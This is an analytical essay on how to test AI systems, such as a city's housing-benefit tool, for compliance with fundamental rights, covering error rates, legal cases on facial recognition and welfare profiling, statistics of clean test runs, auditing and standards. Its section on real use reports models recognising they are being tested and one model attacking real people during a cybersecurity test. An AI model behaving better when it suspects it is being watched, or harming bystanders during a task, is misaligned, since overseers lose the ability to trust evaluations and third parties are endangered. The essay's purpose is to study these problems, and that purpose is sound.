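Each applicant for housing support has her own right to a lawful decision. A system that wrongly refuses one eligible applicant in 1,000 may be more accurate than any office run by people, but its correct decisions about the other 999 do not make up for the wrong done to the one it refused. If she appeals, the reviewer has to look at her file rather than the system's error rate.

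The rate also depends on what the tester counts. Gasiola and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days, or that it will rain for 40% of today. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in one conversation in 10,000. A user who has 500 conversations with it in a year has about a 5% chance of receiving harmful advice at least once. Across a million conversations, about 100 will contain harmful advice, so at least one case is nearly certain. A company could truthfully report the same chatbot's risk as 0.01%, 5% or near certainty.

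Defenders of rates answer that some duties concern how an organisation runs its system as a whole. *Human Rights Indicators* (2012), a guide from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), recommends using both averages and individual cases, though it accepts that averages may seem out of place in human rights work. A state's efforts to provide free legal aid can be measured across a whole community. Evidence of torture has to come mainly from individual cases, although a survey of prisoners can help estimate how common it is.

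The reply is convincing for duties of organisation. If the law requires the city to take reasonable care in designing its system, an error rate of 0.1% is good evidence that it did, especially if other cities do worse. But once an applicant has produced documents showing that she qualifies, that rate is almost no evidence that the city was correct to refuse her. Her case is also only weak evidence that the city designed its system badly. A test report should therefore state which kind of duty its error rate is about.

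### Words that lawyers dispute

The GDPR requires organisations to process data "fairly" and to give people "meaningful information" about automated decisions. Two lawyers can agree on every fact about a refusal letter and still disagree about whether the information in it is meaningful. A benchmark needs an answer key, so its designer has to choose one reading. Developers may then train their models to satisfy that reading before any court has considered it.

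The choice of reading can change results a lot. In LARA, one disputed reading could move the lowest compliance score from 7% to 17%. Wachter and colleagues argue that EU equality law deliberately leaves room for context, so a more precise answer key is not always more accurate. Meanings also change. OHCHR notes that human rights bodies constantly elaborate and interpret what each right requires, so a single judgment may make an answer key from 2024 out of date.

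However, testers can measure the disagreement. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations when the meaning of "probability" is unclear. The same approach works for disputed legal terms. For example, the city could check 200 refusal letters against three increasingly strict readings of "meaningful".

| Reading | Letters that pass |
|---|---|
| The letter names the main reason | 184 (92%) |
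| It also states what would have changed the result | 130 (65%) |
| The applicant can also explain the reason in her own words | 82 (41%) |

The city should rewrite the 16 letters that fail even the loosest reading, whatever a court decides. The 82 letters that pass the strictest reading are probably safe. For the other 102, the result depends on how the law is read, and the city can either wait for a judgment or adopt the stricter standard now.

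The tester also needs to know why the lawyers disagree. Clearer instructions may help if they read the law the same way but mark the same letter differently. But if they disagree about the law itself, training them to agree would only hide the dispute.

This method reports legal uncertainty without resolving it. A court may adopt a reading that is missing from the table. The panel of lawyers has no authority to settle the question, so a reading is not correct just because most of them prefer it.

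### Facts outside the model

A model's outputs cannot show everything that makes a right effective. A refused applicant needs someone who can correct the decision before she loses her home. The city needs enough independence from its supplier to insist on a repair. If it cannot move its records to another company's system, it may have to keep using software it knows is faulty.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that the FRIA covers little of this. Article 27 does not require an assessment for every cloud contract, data-centre investment or partnership over a model. The paper recommends that organisations identify their dependencies and exit options before they deploy a system, then track errors, discriminatory outcomes, staff workload and complaints while they use it.

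Harm can also accumulate across outputs that look acceptable one at a time. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health only slightly. A model judge that grades posts separately could pass all of them. To measure the combined effect, a tester would have to follow users for months and find out what else had changed in their lives.

Supporters of measurement can reply that the UN human rights office has been measuring institutions for years. Under its method, an assessor divides a right into a few attributes. The right to health, for example, has five, including child mortality and access to medicines. The assessor then chooses indicators of three types for each attribute. Structural indicators record commitments, process indicators record efforts to carry them out, and outcome indicators record what people experience.

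| Type | Example from the UN guide | Possible indicator for the housing system |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | When rules on independent inspection of prisons and police cells took effect, and what they cover | Whether the city's rules let applicants ask a person to reconsider a refusal |
| Process | Human rights complaints received, and the share that led to redress | The share of appeals that staff decide before the next rent payment is due |
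| Outcome | Reported miscarriages of justice, and the share of victims compensated within a reasonable time | How many wrongly refused applicants lost their homes, and how many the city rehoused |

OHCHR wants process indicators to connect a commitment to its outcome. For the prohibition of torture, an assessor could record whether police have a code of conduct for interrogations, what share of custodial staff have been formally investigated for abuse, and how many cases of torture people report. The number of cases alone would show the extent of the problem but not why it persists.

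These indicators answer much of the objection about remedies, because delays, corrections and compensation can all be counted. They are less useful for measuring power. The city can count the suppliers that could replace its current one and estimate the cost of switching, but measuring whether applicants keep quiet for fear of annoying the office that pays their rent would be harder. Low complaint numbers could mean that few people were harmed or that few dare to complain.

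OHCHR designed its indicators for states, so applying them to a city or a company requires some adaptation. It intends the indicators to inform qualitative and judicial assessments rather than replace them, and in its guide it rejects using them to rank countries' human rights performance. These limits apply at least as strongly to a benchmark that ranks models, since it contains far less information about people's lives.

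### Meeting the target without respecting the right

Once a measure has consequences for an organisation, the organisation may raise its score without treating anyone better. If the city judges its complaints team by the share of cases closed within 30 days, the team can reject every difficult complaint on day 29. The share would reach 100%, but fewer people would get wrong decisions corrected.

Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing a definition or method that makes a system look less risky. Companies have a motive to do this under the AI Act because Article 6(3) lets them treat some systems on the high-risk list as not high-risk if they conclude that the systems pose no significant risk of harm. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in the Commission's impact assessment or its later guidelines.

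A company could benefit simply by collecting little data. If it estimates the probability of harm as the share of cases with a recorded harm, and it records no harms, its estimate is zero. Suppose a system harms one person in 100. The chance that a random sample contains no harm is

(1 − 0.01)ⁿ

where n is the number of cases. This gives 74% for 30 cases and 5% for 300, so a small sample will usually make the system look harmless.

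A cautious assessor can remove this advantage by using the upper end of a confidence interval, one of the options Gasiola and colleagues discuss. If no harm occurs in 30 cases, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate is 9.5%, and if none occurs in 300 cases, it is 1%. The company would then have a reason to collect more data.

Gaming is a stronger argument against letting companies choose their own measures than against measurement itself. Gasiola and colleagues see the danger in leaving the method to providers and deployers. Without any figures, companies could evade their duties even more easily, because nobody could contradict a company that promised to be fair. Using several measures also helps. If the complaints team rejected every hard case, its closure rate would rise, but so would the number of its decisions that courts overturned. An organisation can still neglect whatever a set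 of measures leaves out.

### Does product-safety law suit rights?

The AI Act regulates high-risk AI much as EU law regulates toys and lifts. The provider identifies the risks, reduces them, follows technical standards and accepts the remaining risk if it is low enough. Scholars disagree about whether this approach can protect rights. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) warn that combining product safety and fundamental rights can fail if the law does not account for the different structures of these two legal traditions.

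An engineer can test a product such as a lift before anyone rides in it, but whether a benefit decision respects an applicant's rights depends partly on the grounds for the decision, the official who reviews it and what the applicant can do next. Kaminski and Selbst (2025), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, therefore object to regulating AI systems as products rather than as bureaucratic processes.

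Kaminski and Selbst also point out that the Act contains no individual right of redress. People can complain to a market surveillance authority, but these authorities exist to supervise products, not to hear claims about fundamental rights. Kaminski and Selbst acknowledge that people may be able to rely on some provisions in national courts. They describe the Act as a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law around a soft centre of technical standards that private bodies write. If those standards are weak, other EU laws may have to provide most of the protection for rights.

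Gauci, in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, compares the AI Act with other laws that require risk assessments. Environmental law often requires an assessment, with public participation, before the authorities approve a project. Under anti-money-laundering law, banks are expected to assess their own risks, keep records and monitor their customers. Gauci places the AI Act closer to the banking model. Authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask for documents and tests, but they cannot stop a system on rights grounds alone. He adds that the duties that "bite hardest are those you can audit". A tester who works only from these duties may therefore produce a thorough report on documentation and technical controls that contains little about the people affected.

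Other critics focus on what the standards leave out. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that product standards concentrate on technical measures, while concerns about rights require looking at the whole social and technical system. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) asks whether all Charter rights will receive equal protection, and what role market surveillance authorities will have in deciding whether a high-risk system has breached one. These questions affect testing because a tester needs to know who can decide that a bad result shows a breach.

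Product law and individual rights conflict mainly over how to treat remaining risk. The draft Act required providers to reduce it "as far as possible", a test that Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called unworkable, especially on a narrow reading. The adopted Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. Product law needs some such limit because no product is perfectly safe. But an applicant whom the city unlawfully refuses does not have to accept the refusal just because the system's error rate is within the expected range.

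Supporters see more promise in the combination. Marion Ho-Dac, a law professor at Artois University, argues that the Act may create a new "human rights risk-based approach", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act* (2026). Gasiola and colleagues argue that regulators would have to intervene in all systems if they didn't classify them by risk. Product rules can also catch a fault before it harms anyone, whereas a court usually hears about it afterwards.

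The supporters argue more convincingly about testing before release, and the critics about what a pass means. If the housing system met every technical standard and still wrongly refused a courier, she could challenge the refusal under benefits law, and perhaps under the GDPR or equality law. Proof that the system met the standards might help the city show that it had taken care, but would not show that she was ineligible.

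## What evidence would be adequate?

Whether evidence is adequate depends on the decision it has to support. In the housing benefit example, the error rate is 15% for eligible applicants with irregular earnings and 3% for the others. These rates give the city ample reason to postpone the launch, and a regulator could reasonably open an inquiry based on them. A courier who sues over her own refusal could use the difference between the rates as evidence of indirect discrimination, but a court would need her file to decide whether she qualified for the benefit.

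### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is missing. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be.

| Decision | Who has to show what | How convincing the evidence must be |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to deploy | The organisation must satisfy itself that the system is lawful, and be able to show this later | Usually no fixed standard; a sensible organisation wants more evidence when errors are grave or hard to reverse |
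| A regulator's inquiry | Under the GDPR, the controller must demonstrate compliance; before imposing a fine, the authority must establish an infringement and at least negligence | Varies with national law |
| An individual's lawsuit | Usually the claimant must prove the breach, but the burden can shift | In English civil courts, more likely than not |

The burden of proof shifts in human rights cases, as it does in EU discrimination claims. Once someone shows that the state has interfered with a right such as privacy, the state has to justify the interference.

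Shifting the burden of proof helps people who cannot see inside a system. In *Danfoss* (1989), employees couldn't tell how their employer had set their wages. The Court of Justice held that if women showed they earned less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its pay system did not discriminate. A rejected job applicant could make a similar argument about hiring software whose workings are secret, though she would still need figures showing a gap.

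The legal standard also differs from the usual statistical one. Researchers often report a difference between groups only if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A judge deciding what is more likely than not can rely on weaker statistics, especially if other evidence, such as a manager's email, supports them.

### Bridges: the missing totals

South Wales Police began using live facial recognition at public events in 2017. Cameras scanned passers-by, software compared their faces with a watchlist, and officers checked each match before approaching anyone. Edward Bridges challenged the practice, and the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020).

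One of these concerned the force's DPIA, which explained how the system worked and recognised that the right to privacy was relevant. The judges thought some criticisms of the DPIA unfair, but it assumed that the force was using the system lawfully. They found that the force's policies gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. One document let officers add "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone who interested the police. Because the DPIA had overlooked this problem, it had not properly assessed the risks to the public. Testing the software could not have supplied the missing evidence, which was a set of written limits on officers' choices.

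Another ground concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges did not allege that the software was biased, and the lower court had rejected his claim partly because there was no firm evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning because the duty exists to make public bodies take reasonable steps to look for such evidence.

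The force had offered an officer's review of 290 alerts.

| | Alerts | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 |

The officer saw no sign of bias by sex or ethnicity. The judges replied that he had counted only people who triggered an alert, without knowing how many people of each sex and ethnicity the cameras had scanned. If the cameras had scanned 50,000 men and 50,000 women, the false-alert rate would have been higher for men (0.25% against 0.17%). If they had scanned 100,000 men and 20,000 women, the rate would have been more than three times as high for women (0.42% against 0.12%).

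The force could not recover those totals because, to protect privacy, it immediately deleted the data of everyone who did not match. The judges accepted this but said that the software might still be biased and needed testing. A laboratory can test it for bias with volunteers whose sex and ethnicity are known.

The supplier's evidence was also inadequate. One of its managers said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its exact composition was a commercial secret. The force obtained this statement only after Bridges sued. The Court of Appeal held that commercial confidentiality might be understandable but did not enable the police to discharge a duty that they could not delegate. Having officers check each match was not enough, because people also misidentify strangers.

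In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) describe the dilemma of how to divide the burden of testing and proof between the government and the person affected. In *Bridges*, the court put the burden of testing on the police but did not require them to prove that the software was free of bias. The court made no finding that the software discriminated.

Evidence about large numbers of people did not help Bridges argue that the police had acted disproportionately. He said the judges should consider everyone the cameras had scanned, but they disagreed because his complaint was about two occasions when the police had used the system near him. They also held that a negligible effect on one person does not become weightier by "simple multiplication" when others are affected too. They accepted that the answer might be different in a challenge to a general policy.

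### SyRI: validation that the court could not see

The Dutch government used SyRI to detect fraud involving benefits, allowances and taxes (The Hague District Court, 2020, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The system linked records from several public bodies and flagged people for investigation. The court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life.

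The state explained the model in outline. Each risk indicator was worth a number of points, with more for less probable circumstances, and only a total at or above a preset cut-off could lead to a potential hit. The state added that an inspectorate had validated the model and that the indicators had worked in practice. The judges couldn't check either statement because they didn't know which indicators the model used, what type of algorithm it was or how the inspectorate had validated it. They also found it hard to see how anyone could contest a risk report without this information.

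The authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts. The judges saw a risk that it would make biased connections, for example with low socio-economic status or an immigrant background, but could not assess whether the safeguards removed that risk. Staff checked for false positives, but the method of final selection was secret. No independent body reviewed a whole project before it began. Each participating authority assessed the need for its own data, and the group advising the minister was made up of bodies with an interest in fighting fraud.

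The Hague District Court decided the SyRI case on transparency, as Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken explain in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (2021). It did not find that SyRI discriminated. It accepted that fraud was a serious problem and did not require the state to prove in advance that the system worked. It also suggested that other legal safeguards might compensate for secrecy. A binding review by an independent body with full access to the model might have been one.

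### Thompson: an evaluation that nobody challenged

In April 2026, High Court judges in England had evidence from an evaluation of facial recognition. London's Metropolitan Police had commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, to run the kind of test that South Wales Police had lacked. Using footage from real operations, the NPL found one false match per 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000 names and one per 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. It found no statistically significant differences by sex or race. According to the judgment, *R (Thompson and Carlo)* (2026), nobody disputed the method or the results. The judges were not referred to the text of the NPL's report and relied on a police witness's description of it.

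The judgment is weak evidence that the software treats everyone equally, because the claimants did not raise that question. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker whom police had stopped after the system matched him to his brother, and Silkie Carlo, a privacy campaigner, argued only that the force's policy left officers too much discretion, and did not rely on the equality duty. The judges dismissed the claim because they found that the policy set clear limits on why and where officers could use the cameras and whom they could look for. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) considers the questions left open by such a narrow challenge.

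The judges also excluded evidence that did not suit the claim. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), they refused to admit a professor's reports on the reach and effectiveness of facial recognition because these did not bear on whether the policy was lawful. The reports might have been useful to a police chief deciding whether to buy the system. The judges rejected much of Carlo's evidence because it was opinion and she had taken the role of an advocate.

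Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues ask why nobody challenged the NPL's evaluation, even though the laboratory had acknowledged its limitations. They point out that lowering the match threshold introduced racial bias. They also object that the police delete watchlists after each operation, so no outsider can check how officers compiled the list or whom the cameras missed. In both *Bridges* and *Thompson*, deletion protected privacy but destroyed evidence of how well the system performed.

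### How many clean runs are enough?

A sample with no errors does not mean that the error rate is zero. From 11 September to the end of 2024, the Metropolitan Police's system produced 453 alerts, none of them false, but between January and 10 October 2025 it produced 12 false ones.

A tester can calculate the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate from n, the number of independent runs that produced no failures:

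upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If 300 test runs produce no breaches, the upper limit on the breach rate is still about 1%, so the result cannot rule out 1,000 breaches in 100,000 decisions. For 453 alerts with no breaches, the limit is about 0.7%. The true rate may be far lower, but these tests do not show that.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failures in 100,000 decisions | Runs needed if none fails | Runs needed if one fails |
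|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

These figures hold only if the tester recognises every failure. If a model judge misses a fifth of them, 300 runs with no detected failures give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.25% rather than 1%.

Small groups need their own samples. If only six of the 300 runs involve applicants who write in Maltese, zero failures among those six is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. To lower that upper limit to 1% for each of ten language groups, the tester needs about 3,000 runs in total, and more to cover combinations such as disabled Maltese speakers.

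A finding of no significant difference between groups needs the same caution. At a false-match rate of one in 6,000, a laboratory that scanned 6,000 Black faces would expect one false match, or two if the true rate for Black people were twice as high. That sample is too small to distinguish reliably between the two rates.

Repeating a test until the system passes also weakens the evidence. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, but if a developer tries ten such versions, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The developer should record every attempt and test the final version on new cases.

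Runs can also resemble one another too closely to count as independent. Suppose a tester writes 30 scenarios and runs each ten times. If a scenario always produces the same outcome, the 300 runs contain no more information than 30. For less extreme cases, statisticians use an approximation:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With r = 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55, and the upper limit rises from 1% to over 5%. LARA, with its ten scenarios, has this weakness. Writing more scenarios usually helps more than repeating the old ones.

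### From the test to real use

These calculations apply only to cases like those in the test. In the NPL's evaluation, a watchlist ten times as long produced roughly ten times as many false matches. According to Oswald and colleagues, the Metropolitan Police have recently used lists of 10,000 to 17,000 names, so the laboratory's result for 1,000 names would greatly understate the number of false matches. A housing office would have the same problem if it tested its system on tidy, complete applications in fluent Dutch when many real applicants send photographs of crumpled payslips. The office can reduce the problem by drawing test cases at random from recent applications.

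Test results also go out of date when the system changes. The High Court lists three match thresholds that the Metropolitan Police used in 2024: 0.6 until June, 0.62 for part of July, and 0.64 from 25 July. The NPL's main figures were for 0.6. A higher threshold causes fewer false alerts but may miss more people on the watchlist. The supplier of a language model may change it without the deployer's knowledge. A test report should therefore identify the version and settings, and the deployer should repeat at least part of the test after every change.

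Some language models also recognise that they are in a test. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

The 96% figure does not show how often suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's own figures come closer to showing this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge scored how strongly that activity connected an awareness of being tested to what the model did. The awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.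 But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

The effect on a test of rights could be large. Suppose a tester runs a customer-service model 1,000 times without finding a violation, and the model suspects a test in 960 of those runs. If suspicion changes its behaviour, only the other 40 runs show how it behaves in ordinary use, and the upper limit on the violation rate rises from 0.3% to about 7%. Even the 7% limit assumes the tester can identify those 40 runs, and a model may suspect a test without writing that it does. The 96% figure came from alignment evaluations, and a model may be less suspicious when a customer asks about a phone bill.

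Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model thinks the situation is not real. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating such conduct as important evidence despite that belief. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss any bad result by saying that the model suspected a simulation.

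A tester can measure how a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour by running the same task in more and less realistic versions and comparing the results. Evidence gathered after launch also helps. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes three forms of oversight: auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Drawing on 25 expert interviews, it examines how all three could become harder as models improve. A benefits office could monitor a model by rechecking a random sample of its real decisions every month, which doesn't depend on whether the model suspects a test.

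### The auditor's access and independence

An auditor can establish only what its access allows.

| What the auditor can use | What it can establish | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | How the system responds to the auditor's own cases | How often such cases occur, and what instructions the system has |
| Test accounts covering the whole service | Whether notices arrive and staff correct errors | Problems that affect only real applicants |
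| Logs, appeals and complaints | What happened to real people | Harm to people who never complained |
| Training data and the model's internals | Where the data came from, and possible signs of test awareness | What staff do with the output |

Even a government institute may depend on a company's cooperation to test its models. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI tested the next version before release. If developers can choose which models to submit, the published results may not be representative.

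An evaluator's independence is a matter of degree. The Metropolitan Police commissioned the NPL's study, but the laboratory neither used nor sold the software. The manager whose statement South Wales Police relied on worked for the supplier. New York's bias audits show that a legal requirement for an independent auditor does not guarantee good data. The auditor's contract should therefore let the auditor choose the test cases without telling the supplier in advance, and publish the findings even if the client dislikes them.

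Secrecy need not prevent a thorough audit. A supplier can show its training data and code to an auditor who promises to keep them confidential, and the auditor can publish error rates and methods without revealing either. People affected by the system would still have to trust the auditor, so a regulator or court should be able to inspect the underlying evidence.

### Who writes the technical standards?

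Under Article 40 of the AI Act, following a harmonised standard can shift the burden of proof in the provider's favour. Such a standard is a technical document that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a high-risk system following it meets the requirements the standard covers. An authority can rebut this presumption only by showing where the system falls short.

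The presumption does not cover requirements that the standard leaves out, the deployer's duty to write a FRIA, or duties under the GDPR and equality law. Under Article 82, an authority can still demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but endangers fundamental rights.

The standards are late, which is partly why the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The Commission requested them in 2023 from two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, with an original deadline of April 2025. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covers quality management. A provider can follow a standard before the Commission publishes a reference to it, but gets no presumption of conformity until then.

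Kaminski and Selbst, among others, object to leaving so much to standards that private bodies write. Suppose a standards committee decided that a hiring tool may wrongly reject qualified women at a rate up to five percentage points higher than the rate for qualified men. The committee would have decided whether that disparity is justified, which equality law leaves to judges, and the presumption of conformity would give its decision legal force under the AI Act.

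Letting every provider pick its own limit may be worse than using a published standard, which at least lets outsiders see and criticise the method. Standards bodies are well placed to specify how many cases to test, which groups to report and how to calculate uncertainty, but legislatures and courts should continue to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable. Article 41 of the AI Act provides a partial remedy by allowing the Commission to adopt its own "common specifications" if harmonised standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights.

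### Joining the evidence into one claim

No single test, document or set of complaints is enough to show that a system respects a right. An assurance case combines these kinds of evidence in a structured argument. The organisation states one precise claim, divides it into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each and records what could prove it wrong. Engineers have long used assurance cases for railways and nuclear plants.

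Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applies a similar structure to the danger of its models pursuing harmful aims. It divides the argument into eight claims, including one that the company has considered the right threats, and lists limitations, such as that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report is the company's assessment of its own models and concerns catastrophic harm, but the structure would also suit a right.

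Suppose the city claims that from January to June its housing system wrongly refused fewer than 1.5% of eligible applicants with irregular earnings.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system seldom makes this error in tests | Three wrong refusals in 600 files from people known to be eligible: 0.5%, with an upper limit of 1.3% | The files differ from this year's applications |
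| The city used the version it tested | The supplier's change log and the city's own record of version numbers | An unrecorded update |
| Real applicants had similar results | Appeals and complaints | Many wrongly refused applicants never complained |

About 4,000 people with irregular earnings applied during those months. Even if all of them were eligible, an error rate of 1.3% would mean at most 52 wrong refusals. But the city's complaint records show 70 successful appeals from this group, so the error rate was at least 1.75% and the claim is false. Without those records, the city would have reached the wrong conclusion from a sound test.

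The structure also helps the city find out why the 70 appeals succeeded. The change log shows that the software stayed the same, so staff look at the applications. In 48 of the 70 cases, the applicant had sent a new type of digital payslip that a delivery company introduced in February, after the test. The software could not read it and treated the income as undeclared. The city now has to correct the fault, reopen every refusal that involved the new payslip, including those that nobody appealed, and add such payslips to the test. The other 22 successful appeals are compatible with the original test result, but they do not confirm it. To estimate how many other people were wrongly refused, the city would have to recheck a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.
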